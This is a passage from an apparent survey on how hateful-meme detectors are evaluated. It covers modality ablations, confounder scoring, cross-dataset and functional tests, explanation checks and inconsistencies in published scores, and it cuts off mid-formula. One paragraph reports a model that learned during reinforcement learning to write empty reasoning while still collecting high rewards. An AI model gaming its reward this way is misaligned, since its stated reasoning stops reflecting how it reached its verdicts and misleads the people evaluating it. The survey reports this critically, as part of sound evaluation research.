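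*Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* reports results for ten one-input models trained on the Hateful Memes dataset, six for images and four for text. The best had a macro-F1 of 0.53, compared with 0.80 for a VLM with 8 billion weights that received both inputs. ResNet-101, one of the image models, had an accuracy of 63% and a macro-F1 of 0.38. Labeling every meme harmless gives the same figures on the unseen test set, so ResNet-101 had apparently learned nothing useful.

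Only part of the gap between 0.53 and 0.80 comes from adding the second input, because the VLM is also much larger than the other models and starts with far more knowledge. Training the same VLM on the text alone would have isolated the image's contribution.

The comparison in *Unpacking Hateful Memes* is fairer because several of its systems use the same kind of encoder. The table shows AUROC averaged over five runs. SHIELD, the paper's own system, adds a fine-tuned language model.

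| System | Hateful Memes | HarMeme | Harm-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, text only | 63.0 | 86.7 | 67.9 |
| CLIP, image only | 79.6 | 92.4 | 68.5 |
| Hate-CLIPper | 80.8 | 91.6 | 70.6 |
| ISSUES | 81.7 | 92.4 | 71.1 |
| SHIELD | 87.5 | 93.8 | 72.6 |

On HarMeme, CLIP's image encoder alone scores as well as ISSUES and higher than Hate-CLIPper, so a high score there is not evidence that a detector combines image and text. The text of many HarMeme memes is enough to determine the label. One example refers to drinking a bottle of disinfectant, which is harmful whatever the picture shows. The image encoder also picks up the overlaid text, so measuring a true picture-only score requires erasing the words first.

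The Harm-P scores are low because the researchers removed the many duplicate memes in the original training, validation and test sets. This cut the training set from 3,020 memes to 1,237. Hate-CLIPper's accuracy was 63.9% on the reduced dataset, while Mei and colleagues list it at 87.6% on the original. The smaller training set and other differences in setup may explain some of the gap, but a detector can also label a copy of a training meme correctly by memorizing the original. Testers should therefore remove duplicates before running any other check.

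If blanking the image or the text changes a detector's verdicts, the detector uses that input, but it may not combine the two. For example, the detector that solves the skunk triplet by adding two scores changes its verdict on the skunk meme if either input is blanked. Blank inputs are also unlike anything in the training data, which alone may make a model behave oddly.

Swapping in another meme's picture keeps the input realistic, but the original label may no longer apply to the new pair. The tester therefore counts how often the model's prediction changes instead of measuring accuracy. Running the model on every pairing of text and picture allows the EMAP calculation, which isolates the interaction between image and text if the words have been erased from the pictures.

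In some datasets, comparing the image with the text may also do little to help a detector. *SZED at ArGuard Shared Tasks* (2026), an entry to a competition on Arabic memes, describes a model that uses the cosine similarity between the CLIP vectors of a meme's text and image as an extra signal of how well they match. The average similarity was 0.236 for hateful memes and 0.238 for harmless ones, so the signal was useless. The paper concludes that the captions and the imagery matter more in this dataset than any mismatch between them. That may be right, but a sarcastic joke and a sarcastic insult can be equally mismatched, so similar averages do not rule out that a meme's meaning depends on the combination of image and text.

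### Scoring confounders by type

A detector that ignores the picture fails on image confounders, where only the picture has changed, and one that ignores the words fails on text confounders. An overall score does not distinguish these failures. *MARMOT* (2021), a paper on combining text and images for classification, notes that the released Hateful Memes data does not mark which memes are confounders. A tester has to identify each type by finding memes with opposite labels that share either their text or their picture.

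*A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020) uses "image confounder" for a pair with the same image and different text, whereas Kiela and colleagues use it for a pair with the same text and different images. The labels "picture changed" and "words changed" are safer. *A Multimodal Framework* also notes that the organisers chose some of the later confounders because VisualBERT misclassified them. This selection lowers VisualBERT's scores on those memes and exaggerates newer models' lead over it.

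Results are easier to interpret if a pair counts as correct only when the detector classifies both memes correctly. On pairs of a hateful meme and its image confounder, a text-only detector has an accuracy of 50% but gets no pairs right. A detector can pass this test by adding separate image and text scores, as the skunk triplet showed, but not by ignoring an input.

Aggarwal and colleagues ran a test of this kind on a late-fusion detector built from RoBERTa and ResNet. They selected 100 hateful memes with well-known people in them. To change the picture, they replaced the person by hand with a counterpart, for example Anne Frank with Adolf Hitler. To change the words, they used Polyjuice, a program that generates altered versions of a sentence. Twelve annotators checked the memes and agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.8). These are the detector's macro-F1 scores:

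| Training data | Picture changed | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| HarMeme | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| MAMI | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Hateful Memes | 0.43 | 0.75 |

Across all versions of the experiment, including some that added automatic captions, the detector scored 0.18 higher on average when the text had changed. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that it responds to changes in the text but hardly at all to changes in the image.

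Another explanation is that ResNet, which was trained to classify objects in photographs, could not tell one famous person from another. The detector might then use the picture and still miss the one change that mattered. The text confounders may also have been easier, since rewriting a sentence can remove the hostile word. The paper does not make clear how many hateful memes each test set contains, and that number affects macro-F1. The experiment shows that this detector was bad at recognising people, but is weaker evidence about detectors with better image encoders.

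The researchers also used Shapley values to estimate how much the text and the image each contributed to the detector's output. This method hides random selections of words and image patches and credits each word or patch with the average change in the output when it is put back. Text received 83% of the credit on average. When the training text included an automatic description of the picture, the text's share fell to 52%, and the detector's F1 also fell.

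These shares do not show whether the detector combines its inputs. Suppose it scores the skunk meme 0.1 with both inputs hidden, 0.5 with only the text, 0.2 with only the picture and 0.9 with both. The text adds 0.4 if it is revealed first and 0.7 if it is revealed second, which averages 0.55. The picture adds 0.1 or 0.4, which averages 0.25. The text's share is therefore 0.55/0.80, or 69%. But 0.3 of the score appears only when the detector has both inputs, and the method splits that amount evenly between them, so a detector with no interaction between text and picture could have the same 69% share.

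Results also depend on the method and the model. Aggarwal and colleagues cite a study of COVID-19 memes by Cuo and colleagues (2022) in which a different technique gave the picture twice as much weight as the text.

### Testing on another dataset

A detector that has learned to combine pictures and words should keep some of that ability on memes from another source. Aggarwal and colleagues tested VisualBERT, UNITER and their late-fusion detector on HarMeme, MAMI and the Hateful Memes dataset. Each model had a macro-F1 between 0.62 and 0.85 on the dataset it was trained on, and scored 0.28 lower on average on the others.

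They then trained text classifiers on about 107,000 posts from nine hate speech datasets that contained no memes, and applied them to the memes' overlaid text. BERT's macro-F1 averaged 0.51 over the three datasets. VisualBERT averaged 0.52, UNITER 0.55 and the late-fusion detector 0.47, even though these figures use the better of two training sets each time. The researchers infer that whatever carries over to new datasets is in the text. But random guessing gives a macro-F1 of about 0.5, so the comparison mainly shows that very little carried over from either kind of model. CLIP's image encoder did as well on Pinterest memes as on the memes it was trained on, which contradicts the claim that only text generalises.

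Mei and colleagues got a much more encouraging result with RA-HMD. After they fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on the Hateful Memes dataset in the ordinary way, its accuracy on HarMeme was 48.5%. With RA-HMD and its nearest-neighbour vote, accuracy was 81.9%, but the vote uses labelled memes from HarMeme's training set. The table gives the other results needed to interpret these two figures.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | HarMeme labels it uses | AUROC | Accuracy |
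|---|---|---|---|
| no fine-tuning | none | 71.4 | 48.6 |
| fine-tuned on Hateful Memes | none | 61.9 | 48.5 |
| the same, with examples in the prompt | four | 69.9 | 52.8 |
| RA-HMD on Hateful Memes, with the vote | training set, for the vote | 89.5 | 81.9 |
| fine-tuned on HarMeme | training set | 91.4 | 79.1 |
| RA-HMD on HarMeme | training set | 93.5 | 88.2 |

Fine-tuning LLaVA on Hateful Memes lowered its AUROC on HarMeme by almost ten points. The fine-tuned model's accuracy was also below the 65% that comes from labelling every HarMeme test meme harmless. RA-HMD did far better, but it had access to about 3,000 labelled HarMeme memes.

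After RA-HMD training on Hateful Memes, Qwen2-VL-7B reached 81.7% on HarMeme with a vote among similar labelled memes, 60.3% when it wrote its answer and 52.2% with its trained classifier. The vote still reached 78.1% when only the small network on top was trained and the large model was left unchanged, so most of the result seems to come from having similar labelled memes to consult. This is useful to a platform, but it is not evidence that an ability to combine picture and words carried over to HarMeme.

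The reverse test, from HarMeme to Hateful Memes, is harder. With the vote and the labelled Hateful Memes training set, LLaVA reached 65.2% and Qwen2-VL-7B 69.3%, compared with 82.1% for Qwen2-VL-7B trained directly on Hateful Memes. This is probably because the most similar stored memes in this dataset are often confounders with the opposite label.

A fall in accuracy on a new dataset can have other causes. HarMeme labels harm and Hateful Memes labels hate, so a detector that perfectly applies one definition will get some memes wrong under the other. Wang and colleagues found the same ambiguity across languages. PromptHate models did well on memes in a language close to their training language, such as Italian after training on Spanish, but badly on memes in distant languages. Language, culture and label definitions all changed at once, so the scores alone don't identify which caused the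 failure.

### Functional tests and FBHM

A functional test uses purpose-made memes that each test one ability, which makes the cause of a failure easier to find. *FBHM*, from May 2026, applies this approach to hateful memes. Four researchers chose 500 base memes covering 25 mechanisms and made ten versions of each, changing only the group it refers to. The groups include Muslims, Jews, women, men, immigrants and disabled people. Some mechanisms test picture formats, visual metaphors or irony. Others use harmless memes that resemble hateful ones, such as counterspeech, which criticises hatred. Two experts labelled the base memes independently and agreed with a kappa of 0.84.

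If a model catches the version of a meme about one group but misses the version about another, the group must be the reason. If it misses all ten versions, the cause is probably the mechanism. An ordinary collection of memes cannot separate these causes, because each group tends to appear in different kinds of memes.

The researchers used 500 memes to adapt models and tested on the other 4,500, of which 3,000 are hateful. The table shows macro-F1 on the Hateful Memes seen test set and on the new memes. The last two columns are calculated from the reported accuracy and macro-F1, which together determine how many hateful and non-hateful memes a model flagged.

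| Model | Hateful Memes | New memes | Hateful memes flagged | Harmless memes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, no fine-tuning | 68.3 | 46.0 | 71% | 78% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned on Hateful Memes | 74.1 | 45.5 | 72% | 80% |
| Pixtral-12B, no fine-tuning | 58.7 | 41.5 | 97% | 98% |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.6 | 50.2 | 74% | 73% |

The researchers call these scores near-random and attribute them to shortcuts that the models learned from existing datasets. But Qwen3 flags harmless memes slightly more often than hateful ones, which is a systematic error rather than a near-random one. This fits the idea that the models react to hostile words and names of groups, which the harmless memes were designed to contain.

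The evidence that these shortcuts come from existing datasets is weaker. Qwen3 scored 46.0 before it was fine-tuned on any memes and 45.5 afterwards, so fine-tuning on Hateful Memes neither created nor removed the problem. The more likely source is the model's general training, which would also explain why GPT-5-mini has the same problem.

The 67% share of hateful memes in the test set does not explain the low scores either. With the same flagging rates on a balanced set, the fine-tuned Qwen3 would have an even lower macro-F1 of about 42. The share does affect accuracy comparisons between models. Pixtral has 65% accuracy because it flags nearly everything, while the fine-tuned Qwen3 has 55%.

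A stronger reason for caution is that the 1,500 harmless test memes come from only 150 base memes and include no ordinary harmless memes, such as a cat complaining about Monday. A model that fails on these memes could still raise few false alarms on a platform where most posts are ordinary. The tested models are also small (the open ones have 8 to 12 billion weights, and the closed ones are "mini" versions), so larger models might do much better.

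### Recovery from 500 examples

The researchers then tried to repair the models with the 500 memes they had kept back, which come from 50 base memes. Ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA barely changed Qwen3's score on the new memes, and neither did putting 32 labelled examples in the prompt. What worked was steering, which leaves the model's weights alone and adds a learned vector to its internal state at every layer:

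$$h'_l = h_l + c\,\alpha_l v_l$$

Here $h_l$ is the state at layer $l$, $v_l$ is the vector learned for that layer, $\alpha_l$ is its learned strength, and $c$ is a single multiplier set after training. Training pushes the steered model towards the correct label and towards the answers it would give with 32 examples in its prompt. The method learns only about 131,000 numbers.

The three versions of Qwen3 (not fine-tuned, fine-tuned on Hateful Memes and fine-tuned on MAMI) rose to macro-F1 scores of 72.8, 74.5 and 75.4. The version fine-tuned on Hateful Memes now flagged 86% of the hateful memes and 38% of the harmless ones. Other models recovered much less. Two versions of Pixtral reached 58 or 59 and the third reached 71.6, while InternVL3.5-8B stayed between 52 and 57.

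Qwen3's quick recovery suggests that it could already extract most of the relevant information from the memes but was using it wrongly. It could also have learned new shortcuts. The 500 training memes and the test memes share the same 25 mechanisms, and some mechanisms have only one label. For example, all the counterspeech memes are harmless, so a model can learn that this style is harmless without working out what any particular meme means. Leaving a few mechanisms out of the training set entirely would test whether Qwen3 learned such shortcuts.

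The researchers also report that steering preserved or improved Qwen3's scores on Hateful Memes, raising the version fine-tuned on that dataset from 74.1 to 76.0. But they chose the multiplier $c$ separately for each dataset. A platform receives all kinds of memes mixed together and would need one value for all of them.

The researchers examined how the best steered model used its inputs by covering the words and parts of the picture one at a time in 200 memes, 50 for each combination of label and verdict. For 84% of the hateful memes that the model had caught, covering a single part never changed the verdict. They interpret this as a sign that the model merges picture and words into one concept. The verdicts would also stay the same if the words alone and the picture alone were each enough to trigger a "hateful" verdict, or if the model leaned towards that verdict.

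Covering part of a meme changed the model's verdict from harmless to hateful on 60 of 100 memes, and from hateful to harmless on only 27 of 100. These counts are some evidence that the model leans toward "hateful".

### False alarms on counterspeech

Qwen3, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini all tended to flag counterspeech. A meme with the caption "people who hate immigrants" over a picture of a clown would mock the haters, even though the caption puts "hate" next to a word for a protected group. A model that reacts only to the words will flag it, but one that uses the picture to interpret the caption should not.

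With 32 examples in its prompt, Qwen3 without fine-tuning correctly classified about 25% of all harmless contrast memes, including counterspeech. Steering raised this to 66%, so about a third were still wrongly flagged as hateful. The researchers consider errors on counterspeech the most serious of these for fairness, because a platform that acts on them removes posts by people defending a group.

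Counterspeech is also a useful test of whether a model combines image and text, because it often contains the same vocabulary as the hatred it criticises. A high score on ordinary hateful memes and a low one on counterspeech suggest that a detector relies on the vocabulary. The test also needs hateful memes with the same words, because a model that flags nothing would get every counterspeech meme right.

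### Reading the explanations

Scores don't show when a model reaches a correct verdict for a bad reason. Chowdhury and colleagues read the explanations of four VLMs on 500 Hateful Memes examples and found several such cases. For example, LLaVA invented a quotation, and GPT-4o mini focused on the harmless part of a racist caption.

LLaVA and Claude 3 Haiku both flagged a harmless meme containing the word "Jewish" as derogatory towards a religious group. Models reacted to group names in the same way in the functional tests. The opposite error occurred with a hateful meme that put a caption about a family trip to Mexico over a picture of migrants in distress. Claude 3 Haiku described it as a family trip, which suggests that it missed what the picture showed. Qwen2 noticed the border patrol agent and the irony but still called the meme harmless. It seems to have understood the picture but failed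 to conclude that the meme was hateful, so a better image encoder would probably not have helped it.

The study gives examples but no rates, and its models are old, so it can't show how often newer models reach correct verdicts for the wrong reasons. Most error analyses look only at incorrect verdicts, but a tester can measure this by having people rate the models' explanations for a random sample of correct ones.

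A good explanation does not prove that the model used it to choose the label. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* describes a model that learned, during reinforcement learning, to write very short or empty reasoning while still earning high rewards. The researchers had to add a reward for reasoning that met a minimum length. Evidently the model could often get the label right without the reasoning meant to support it.

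The same paper shows that a model's verdicts can improve without its explanations improving. Across nine models without fine-tuning, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised macro-F1 on the Hateful Memes dataset by 0.022 on average, but the models' explanations became less similar to human-written ones, by about six points on a 100-point scale. The researchers think that reasoning makes the explanations less like the human ones in style, which are short, so the drop may reflect wording more than quality.

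A tester can check a model's explanation by changing the detail it mentions. For example, if the explanation is that the skunk meme is insulting because skunks smell bad, the tester replaces the skunk with a rabbit. If the verdict stays the same, it did not depend on the skunk, despite the explanation. This takes a person a few minutes per meme, so it suits a sample of perhaps 50 or 100 memes.

### A short protocol

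1. Remove duplicates between the training and test memes, including copies with small differences in size or cropping. Publish how many there were.
2. Train text-only and image-only versions of the same model, with the overlaid text erased from the images in the image-only version. Publish their scores next to the full model's, together with those of a model that adds separate text and image scores and of a program that gives every meme the more common label. Repeat each training run several times, since many reported gains are only a point or two.
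3. Swap texts and pictures in the trained model and publish its EMAP score.
4. Group the confounders by whether the words or the picture changed. Publish the share of pairs of each type in which the model gets both memes right.
5. Test on a dataset with a similar definition of hate. Publish one score without any labelled memes from that dataset and another with them, and give their number. If a method uses such memes, compare it with a model fine-tuned on the same ones.
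6. Run functional tests that include counterspeech and ordinary harmless memes. Publish the share of hateful memes flagged and the share of harmless memes flagged as two separate numbers. If the model was adapted on some of the test's mechanisms, report its score on the others.
7. Have people read explanations for a random sample of right and wrong verdicts, and change the detail that each explanation relies on. Publish how often a right verdict had a wrong reason and how often the verdict survived the change.

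A team with little time should start with steps 1, 2 and 4. These steps need only the Hateful Memes dataset, and they catch detectors that memorise memes or ignore either the image or the text.

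## How reported scores have changed since 2020

Few papers on hateful memes report checks like those in the protocol above. Most give an AUROC or an accuracy on the Hateful Memes dataset and compare it with scores from older papers. Detectors have clearly improved since 2020, but two-thirds of the gain in AUROC came by 2022, and some of the apparent progress comes from differences in how researchers ran their tests.

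### Systems trained on the Hateful Memes dataset

Every system in this table learned from the dataset's labelled memes before its test.

| Year | System | What the developers trained | Test set | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | VisualBERT COCO | one early-fusion transformer | seen | AUROC 75.4, accuracy 69.5 |
| 2020 | Zhu's competition winner | four transformers, with outside labels | unseen | AUROC 84.5 |
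| 2022 | Hate-CLIPper | small layers on frozen CLIP | seen | AUROC 85.8 |
| 2023 | RGCL | the same, with retrieved examples | seen | AUROC 87.0, accuracy 78.8 |
| 2023 | ISSUES | small networks around CLIP | unseen | AUROC 85.5, accuracy 77.7 |
| 2024 | PaLI-X-VPD | a VLM with 55 billion weights | seen | AUROC 89.2, accuracy 80.8 |
| 2025 | RA-HMD | Qwen2-VL-7B, in two stages | seen | AUROC 91.1, accuracy 82.1 |
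| 2025 | ExPO-HM | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with rewarded explanations | seen | macro-F1 81.1 |
| 2026 | ProKDA | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in three stages | seen | accuracy 83.5, macro-F1 83.4 |

The PaLI-X-VPD scores come from Mei and colleagues, who list them next to their own results on the seen test set.

AUROC on the seen set rose by 15.7 points in five years. Of those points, 10.4 came by 2022, when Hate-CLIPper replaced older encoders with CLIP. Accuracy rose from 69.5% to 83.5%, which nearly halved the number of errors.

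VisualBERT is a low starting point, though, because Zhu's winning system beat it by about ten points of AUROC on the unseen set within the same year. Three years later, ISSUES scored only one point higher than Zhu's system on that set, although it didn't need four transformers or a paid labelling service. Systems tested on both sets score slightly higher on the seen one, by 0.8 points for VisualBERT COCO and 1.4 for Hate-CLIPper. Zhu's system would therefore probably have scored about 85 or 86 on the seen set, level with Hate-CLIPper, so the real gain since the end of 2020 is probably five or six points.

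Most of that later gain came from large VLMs, but not from their size alone. RA-HMD scores higher than PaLI-X-VPD with about an eighth of the weights. Mei and colleagues point out that fine-tuned CLIP classifiers had beaten Flamingo, a VLM with 80 billion weights, after ordinary fine-tuning.

### Models without training on labelled memes

The next table covers models that received a prompt and no fine-tuning.

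| Year of test | Model | Test memes | Accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | LLaVA-1.5-7B | seen test set | 57.6 | Mei and colleagues |
| 2025 | Qwen2-VL-7B | seen test set | 63.2 | Mei and colleagues |
| 2025 | GPT-4o | seen test set | 65.0 | Mei and colleagues |
| 2026 | Pixtral-12B | seen test set | 61.4 | *FBHM* |
| 2026 | Qwen3-VL-8B | seen test set | 68.6 | *FBHM* |
| 2026 | GPT-4.1-mini | seen test set | 70.2 | *FBHM* |
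| 2026 | GPT-5-mini | seen test set | 74.2 | *FBHM* |
| 2026 | GPT-4o mini | development set | about 64 | Chowdhury and colleagues |
| 2026 | GPT-5.1 | sample of 407 | 80 | Herrmann and colleagues |

(The GPT-4o mini figure follows from its recall, which was 51% for hateful and 77% for harmless memes.)

GPT-5-mini is more accurate than the 2020 VisualBERT baseline, which was trained on 8,500 labelled memes, but it is about nine points behind ProKDA. With 32 labelled examples in the prompt, GPT-4.1-mini rose to 72.5% and GPT-5-mini fell to 72.8%, which did not close the gap.

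GPT-5-mini's unrounded accuracy is 74.15%, which is not possible on 1,000 memes because each meme is worth 0.1 percentage points. Some memes evidently had no usable answer and dropped out of the count. The figure fits 998 answered memes, but it also fits smaller numbers.

GPT-5.1's 80% is six points higher than GPT-5-mini's score, but the two models were tested on different memes. Herrmann and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on memes from the whole dataset, most of which is the original training set, where many hateful memes are hateful in their text alone. About 35% of their sample is hateful, so a program that labels every meme harmless would score 65%. The imbalance doesn't raise GPT-5.1's score, though. It missed 17% of the hateful memes and flagged 22% of the harmless ones, and with those error rates it would also score about 80% on a balanced set.

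However, the memes in this sample may be easier than those in the seen test set. Without fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 68% on this sample, but Xu and colleagues measured 63.4% for it on the seen test set. That gap is only a rough guide to the difference in difficulty, because the prompts also differed and a model that flags few memes scores higher on a mostly harmless sample. With 407 memes, sampling error alone is about four points either way. GPT-5.1 is probably better at this task than GPT-5-mini, but it is unclear by how much.

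As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of the Claude 5, GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models on the Hateful Memes dataset. A table by Chowdhury and colleagues lists an F1 of 0.51 on hateful memes for "Claude 5 Haiku", but this is almost certainly a misprint for Claude 3 Haiku, the model named in the matching row for prompts without examples.

Researchers have tested somewhat older models on other collections. *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* (2026) tested Gemini 3 on 2,455 memes, with and without their accompanying posts. *AHA-Memes* found that vision-language models without fine-tuning missed many hateful Arabic memes, while a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B caught roughly two-thirds of them. Errors also rose with the length of the Arabic text, most steeply for Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.1 instead tended slightly towards flagging too many of the English memes, so a model's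 errors on one collection do not reliably predict its errors on another.

### MAMI, HarMeme and PrideMM

On other datasets, the gap between trained and untrained models ranges from zero to almost ten points. The table shows leading published accuracies for both kinds of model, next to the accuracy of giving every meme the more common label.

| Dataset | Test memes | One label for all | Without fine-tuning | Fine-tuned |
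|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes, seen | 1,000 | 51.0 | 75.8 (ALARM) | 83.5 (ProKDA) |
| MAMI | 1,000 | 50.0 | 84.9 (GPT-5-mini) | 83.1 (ProKDA) |
| HarMeme | 354 | 65.0 | 78.8 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 88.2 (RA-HMD) |
| PrideMM | 507 | 51.3 | 71.6 (U-CoT+) | 80.3 (ProKDA) |

ALARM and U-CoT+ are the agent systems that split the work into several model calls.

GPT-5-mini, without task-specific training, is roughly level with the best trained system on MAMI, which asks whether a meme is misogynistic. Its lead of about 18 memes in 1,000 is within sampling error. Fine-tuning also adds little for open models on this dataset. In the *FBHM* tests, it raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 78.7% to 80.4% on MAMI, compared with a gain of 6.2 points on the Hateful Memes dataset. MAMI has no constructed confounders and a single target group, so a general-purpose model may already have learned most of what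 the task requires.

GPT-4o's reported score on MAMI varies widely between studies. Mei and colleagues report 62.9%, while Wizwand's *Harmful Meme Detection on MAMI (test)*, a leaderboard that collects published results, lists 81.0% from a paper of July 2025. Both tests used GPT-4o without labelled examples, and the 18-point difference is larger than the gap between fine-tuned CLIP (68.4%) and ProKDA. A new trained system therefore appears to be a much larger improvement when it is compared with the lower figure.

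*Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026) tested four large models on HarMeme. All four ranked high in April 2026 on MMMU-Pro, a general test of questions about images. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 78.8% accuracy, GPT-5.5 69.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 68.4% and Kimi K2.6 61.8%. The test used 354 memes, the same number as HarMeme's test set, and Claude's scores also fit that set. Catching 92 of its 124 harmful memes and passing 187 of its 230 harmless ones would give an accuracy of 78.81% and an AUROC of 77.75, exactly as reported.

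GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were only three or four points more accurate than a program that calls every meme harmless, and Kimi was less accurate than that program. Longer reasoning did not help. Gemini used about five times as many tokens as Claude and was ten points less accurate. RGCL, a compact classifier from 2023, reaches 87.0% on HarMeme. Its advantage probably comes more from knowing how the dataset is labeled than from understanding memes. HarMeme's positive label includes "partially harmful" memes, and a model that has seen no examples can hardly guess where the annotators drew that line.

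On PrideMM, accuracy rose from 76.1% for MemeCLIP in 2024 to 78.1% for RA-HMD and 80.3% for ProKDA. ProKDA classified 21 more memes correctly than MemeCLIP.

### Why two papers' scores may not be comparable

Papers can report different scores for the same system. Hate-CLIPper's AUROC on the Hateful Memes dataset is 85.8 in its own paper, 85.5 in tests by Mei and colleagues, 84.4 in tests by Burbi and colleagues, who used the unseen set, and 80.8 in *Unpacking Hateful Memes*. This five-point spread is almost as large as the difference between Hate-CLIPper and RA-HMD, which came three years later.

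Researchers using the same 1,000 memes may still have different labels for them. Mei and colleagues list the seen test set of the Hateful Memes dataset as 500 hateful and 500 harmless memes. Xu and colleagues list the same counts, but their scores are inconsistent with those counts. Macro-F1 and weighted F1 must be identical when the classes are equally large, and the two scores do match in Xu and colleagues' results on MAMI. On Hateful Memes they differ slightly, with a macro-F1 of 60.19 and a weighted F1 of 60.42 for the untrained 7B model.

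These figures fit a test set with 510 harmless and 490 hateful memes, the counts under the original labels. With that split, ProKDA's accuracy of 83.5%, macro-F1 of 83.41 and weighted F1 of 83.44 are possible only if it caught 381 of the 490 hateful memes and wrongly flagged 56 of the 510 harmless ones. If Mei and colleagues did test RA-HMD on the balanced version, at least ten memes had different labels in the two tests, and ProKDA's lead over RA-HMD is 14 memes.

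Among the trained systems in the table, RA-HMD has the highest AUROC and ProKDA has the highest accuracy. Xu and colleagues do not report AUROC for ProKDA, so we can't tell which of the two ranks memes better. The choice of evaluation set affects accuracy more than AUROC because the unseen set has a larger share of harmless memes.

A new method can look good because it is compared with a poorly trained baseline. In *GatedCLIP*, Guo, Zhang and Zeng (2026) report an AUROC of 0.49 for a CLIP baseline and 0.66 for their system, which they describe as a relative improvement of 35%. Mei and colleagues measured 0.798 for fine-tuned CLIP, whereas Guo and colleagues froze a smaller version of CLIP, averaged its image and text vectors and trained one linear layer on the result.

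That design is too simple to score very well, but it should not do worse than guessing. Burbi and colleagues got 82.9 from a sum of CLIP's two vectors. Guo and colleagues may have caused the low score by randomly mirroring half of the training images, which also mirrors the words printed on them. Their learning rate may also have been too low for a single layer. The improved system's 0.66 (66 on the same scale) is below the 69.0 that a text-only BERT model reached in 2020, so it gives no evidence that gated fusion helps.

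Plain fine-tuning of a VLM varies as much, although papers treat it as a standard baseline:

| Fine-tuned model | Accuracy on the seen test set | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78.7 | Mei and colleagues |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 78.6 | Mei and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.6 | Xu and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.8 | *FBHM* |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 73.2 | *FBHM* |
| Pixtral-12B | 59.9 | *FBHM* |

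The oldest model has the highest score, and Pixtral scored lower after fine-tuning than before. Newer VLMs are better at almost everything else, so these results probably reflect differences in training, such as the number of passes through the data and the effort spent choosing settings. The choice of baseline therefore affects how much credit ProKDA deserves. It scores 7.9 points higher than Xu and colleagues' own fine-tuned baseline, but only 4.9 points higher than Mei and colleagues', which uses an older model of the same family.

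Xu and colleagues took most of the competing models' scores from the original papers. They list MIND, one of the agent systems, with an accuracy of 66.4% and a macro-F1 of 68.4. With two classes, macro-F1 cannot exceed accuracy on the same predictions, so at least one of these numbers is wrong or measures something else. Their table also gives RA-HMD an accuracy of 80.8% with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, although Mei and colleagues report 82.1% with the older Qwen2-VL-7B. ProKDA leads RA-HMD by 2.7 points using the first figure and 1.4 using the second.

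Percentages can mislead in the same way. Xu and colleagues write that ProKDA improves weighted F1 by 10.9% over plain fine-tuning, but this is a relative increase. The score rises from 75.2 to 83.4, a gain of 8.2 points.

Guo and colleagues stopped training when the AUROC on the 500 development memes stopped improving, and then reported the AUROC on those same memes. The best of several noisy scores is on average too high, because it is partly the best by chance. They call reporting on this set standard practice, but the seen test set exists for reporting scores.

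Reporting only the best run can also inflate scores. Herrmann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the original labels and their own labels for tone and content, and it scored 82% on the 407 memes, two points more than GPT-5.1. When they repeated the best settings with five random seeds, accuracy on the validation memes averaged 68%, with a standard deviation of nine points, mainly because some runs produced text with no readable label. Most papers do not publish such averages, but theirs does in an appendix. A platform that trained the model once could easily get a much worse detector than the 82% suggests.

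The dataset has been available since 2020, so large models trained on internet data may have been trained on its test memes, perhaps with their labels or with published explanations of why they are hateful. The open models show little sign of having memorised the labels, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B gets only 63.4% without fine-tuning. GPT-5.1's 80%, however, could include some recall. Researchers can't inspect the training data of closed models, but they could test these models on new memes made with the same definition of hatefulness and the same mix of confounders. The FBHM memes are harder by design, so a low score on them can't be used to tell whether a model remembered the older ones.

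### Have detectors passed people?

Kumar and Nandakumar wrote in 2022 that Hate-CLIPper's AUROC of 85.8 surpassed the human score of 82.65. Every later system in the first table also surpassed the human score, by up to 8.5 points. That score comes from the first version of Facebook AI's 2020 paper on the dataset, which reports a human accuracy of 84.70% and an AUROC of 82.65. The later version of the paper gives the same accuracy but omits the AUROC.

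The two numbers do not fit together. According to the paper, annotators labelled the test memes, and it mentions no graded scores. A rater who only answers yes or no puts every meme in one of two groups. Let $t$ be the share of hateful memes that the rater flags and $s$ the share of harmless memes that the rater passes. In a random pair of one hateful and one harmless meme, the rater orders them correctly with probability $ts$. If both get the same answer, the pair is a tie and counts half:

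$$\text{AUROC} = ts + \tfrac12\big[t(1-s) + (1-t)s\big] = \frac{t+s}{2}$$

For yes-or-no labels, AUROC is the average of the share of hateful memes labelled correctly, $t$, and the share of harmless memes labelled correctly, $s$. This is almost the same as accuracy on a test set with 490 hateful and 510 harmless memes, where accuracy is $0.49t + 0.51s$. An accuracy of 84.7% then allows an AUROC between 84.4 and 85.0, so 82.65 cannot be the AUROC of these labels on the whole test set. Facebook AI may have averaged over batches of memes, or used a different set of memes or labels, but the paper gives no explanation.

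Muennighoff's explanation is that people are worse at assigning probabilities than at answering yes or no, but this would apply only if the raters had assigned probabilities. Even then the result would be surprising, because graded answers normally add information and raise AUROC.

Even with the figure corrected to about 84.7, the comparison is unfair. AUROC gives full credit for each pair of memes, one hateful and one not, that is ranked correctly, but only half credit for a tie, and yes-or-no ratings produce many ties. If RA-HMD's scores were reduced to yes-or-no labels, its AUROC would fall from 91.1 to about 82, close to its accuracy.

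A rough conversion puts people and models on the same scale. Suppose that a rater has some inner sense of how hateful each meme is, and that this sense follows two bell curves of equal width, one for hateful memes and one for harmless ones. If the centres of the curves are $d$ standard deviations apart, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, then on a balanced set

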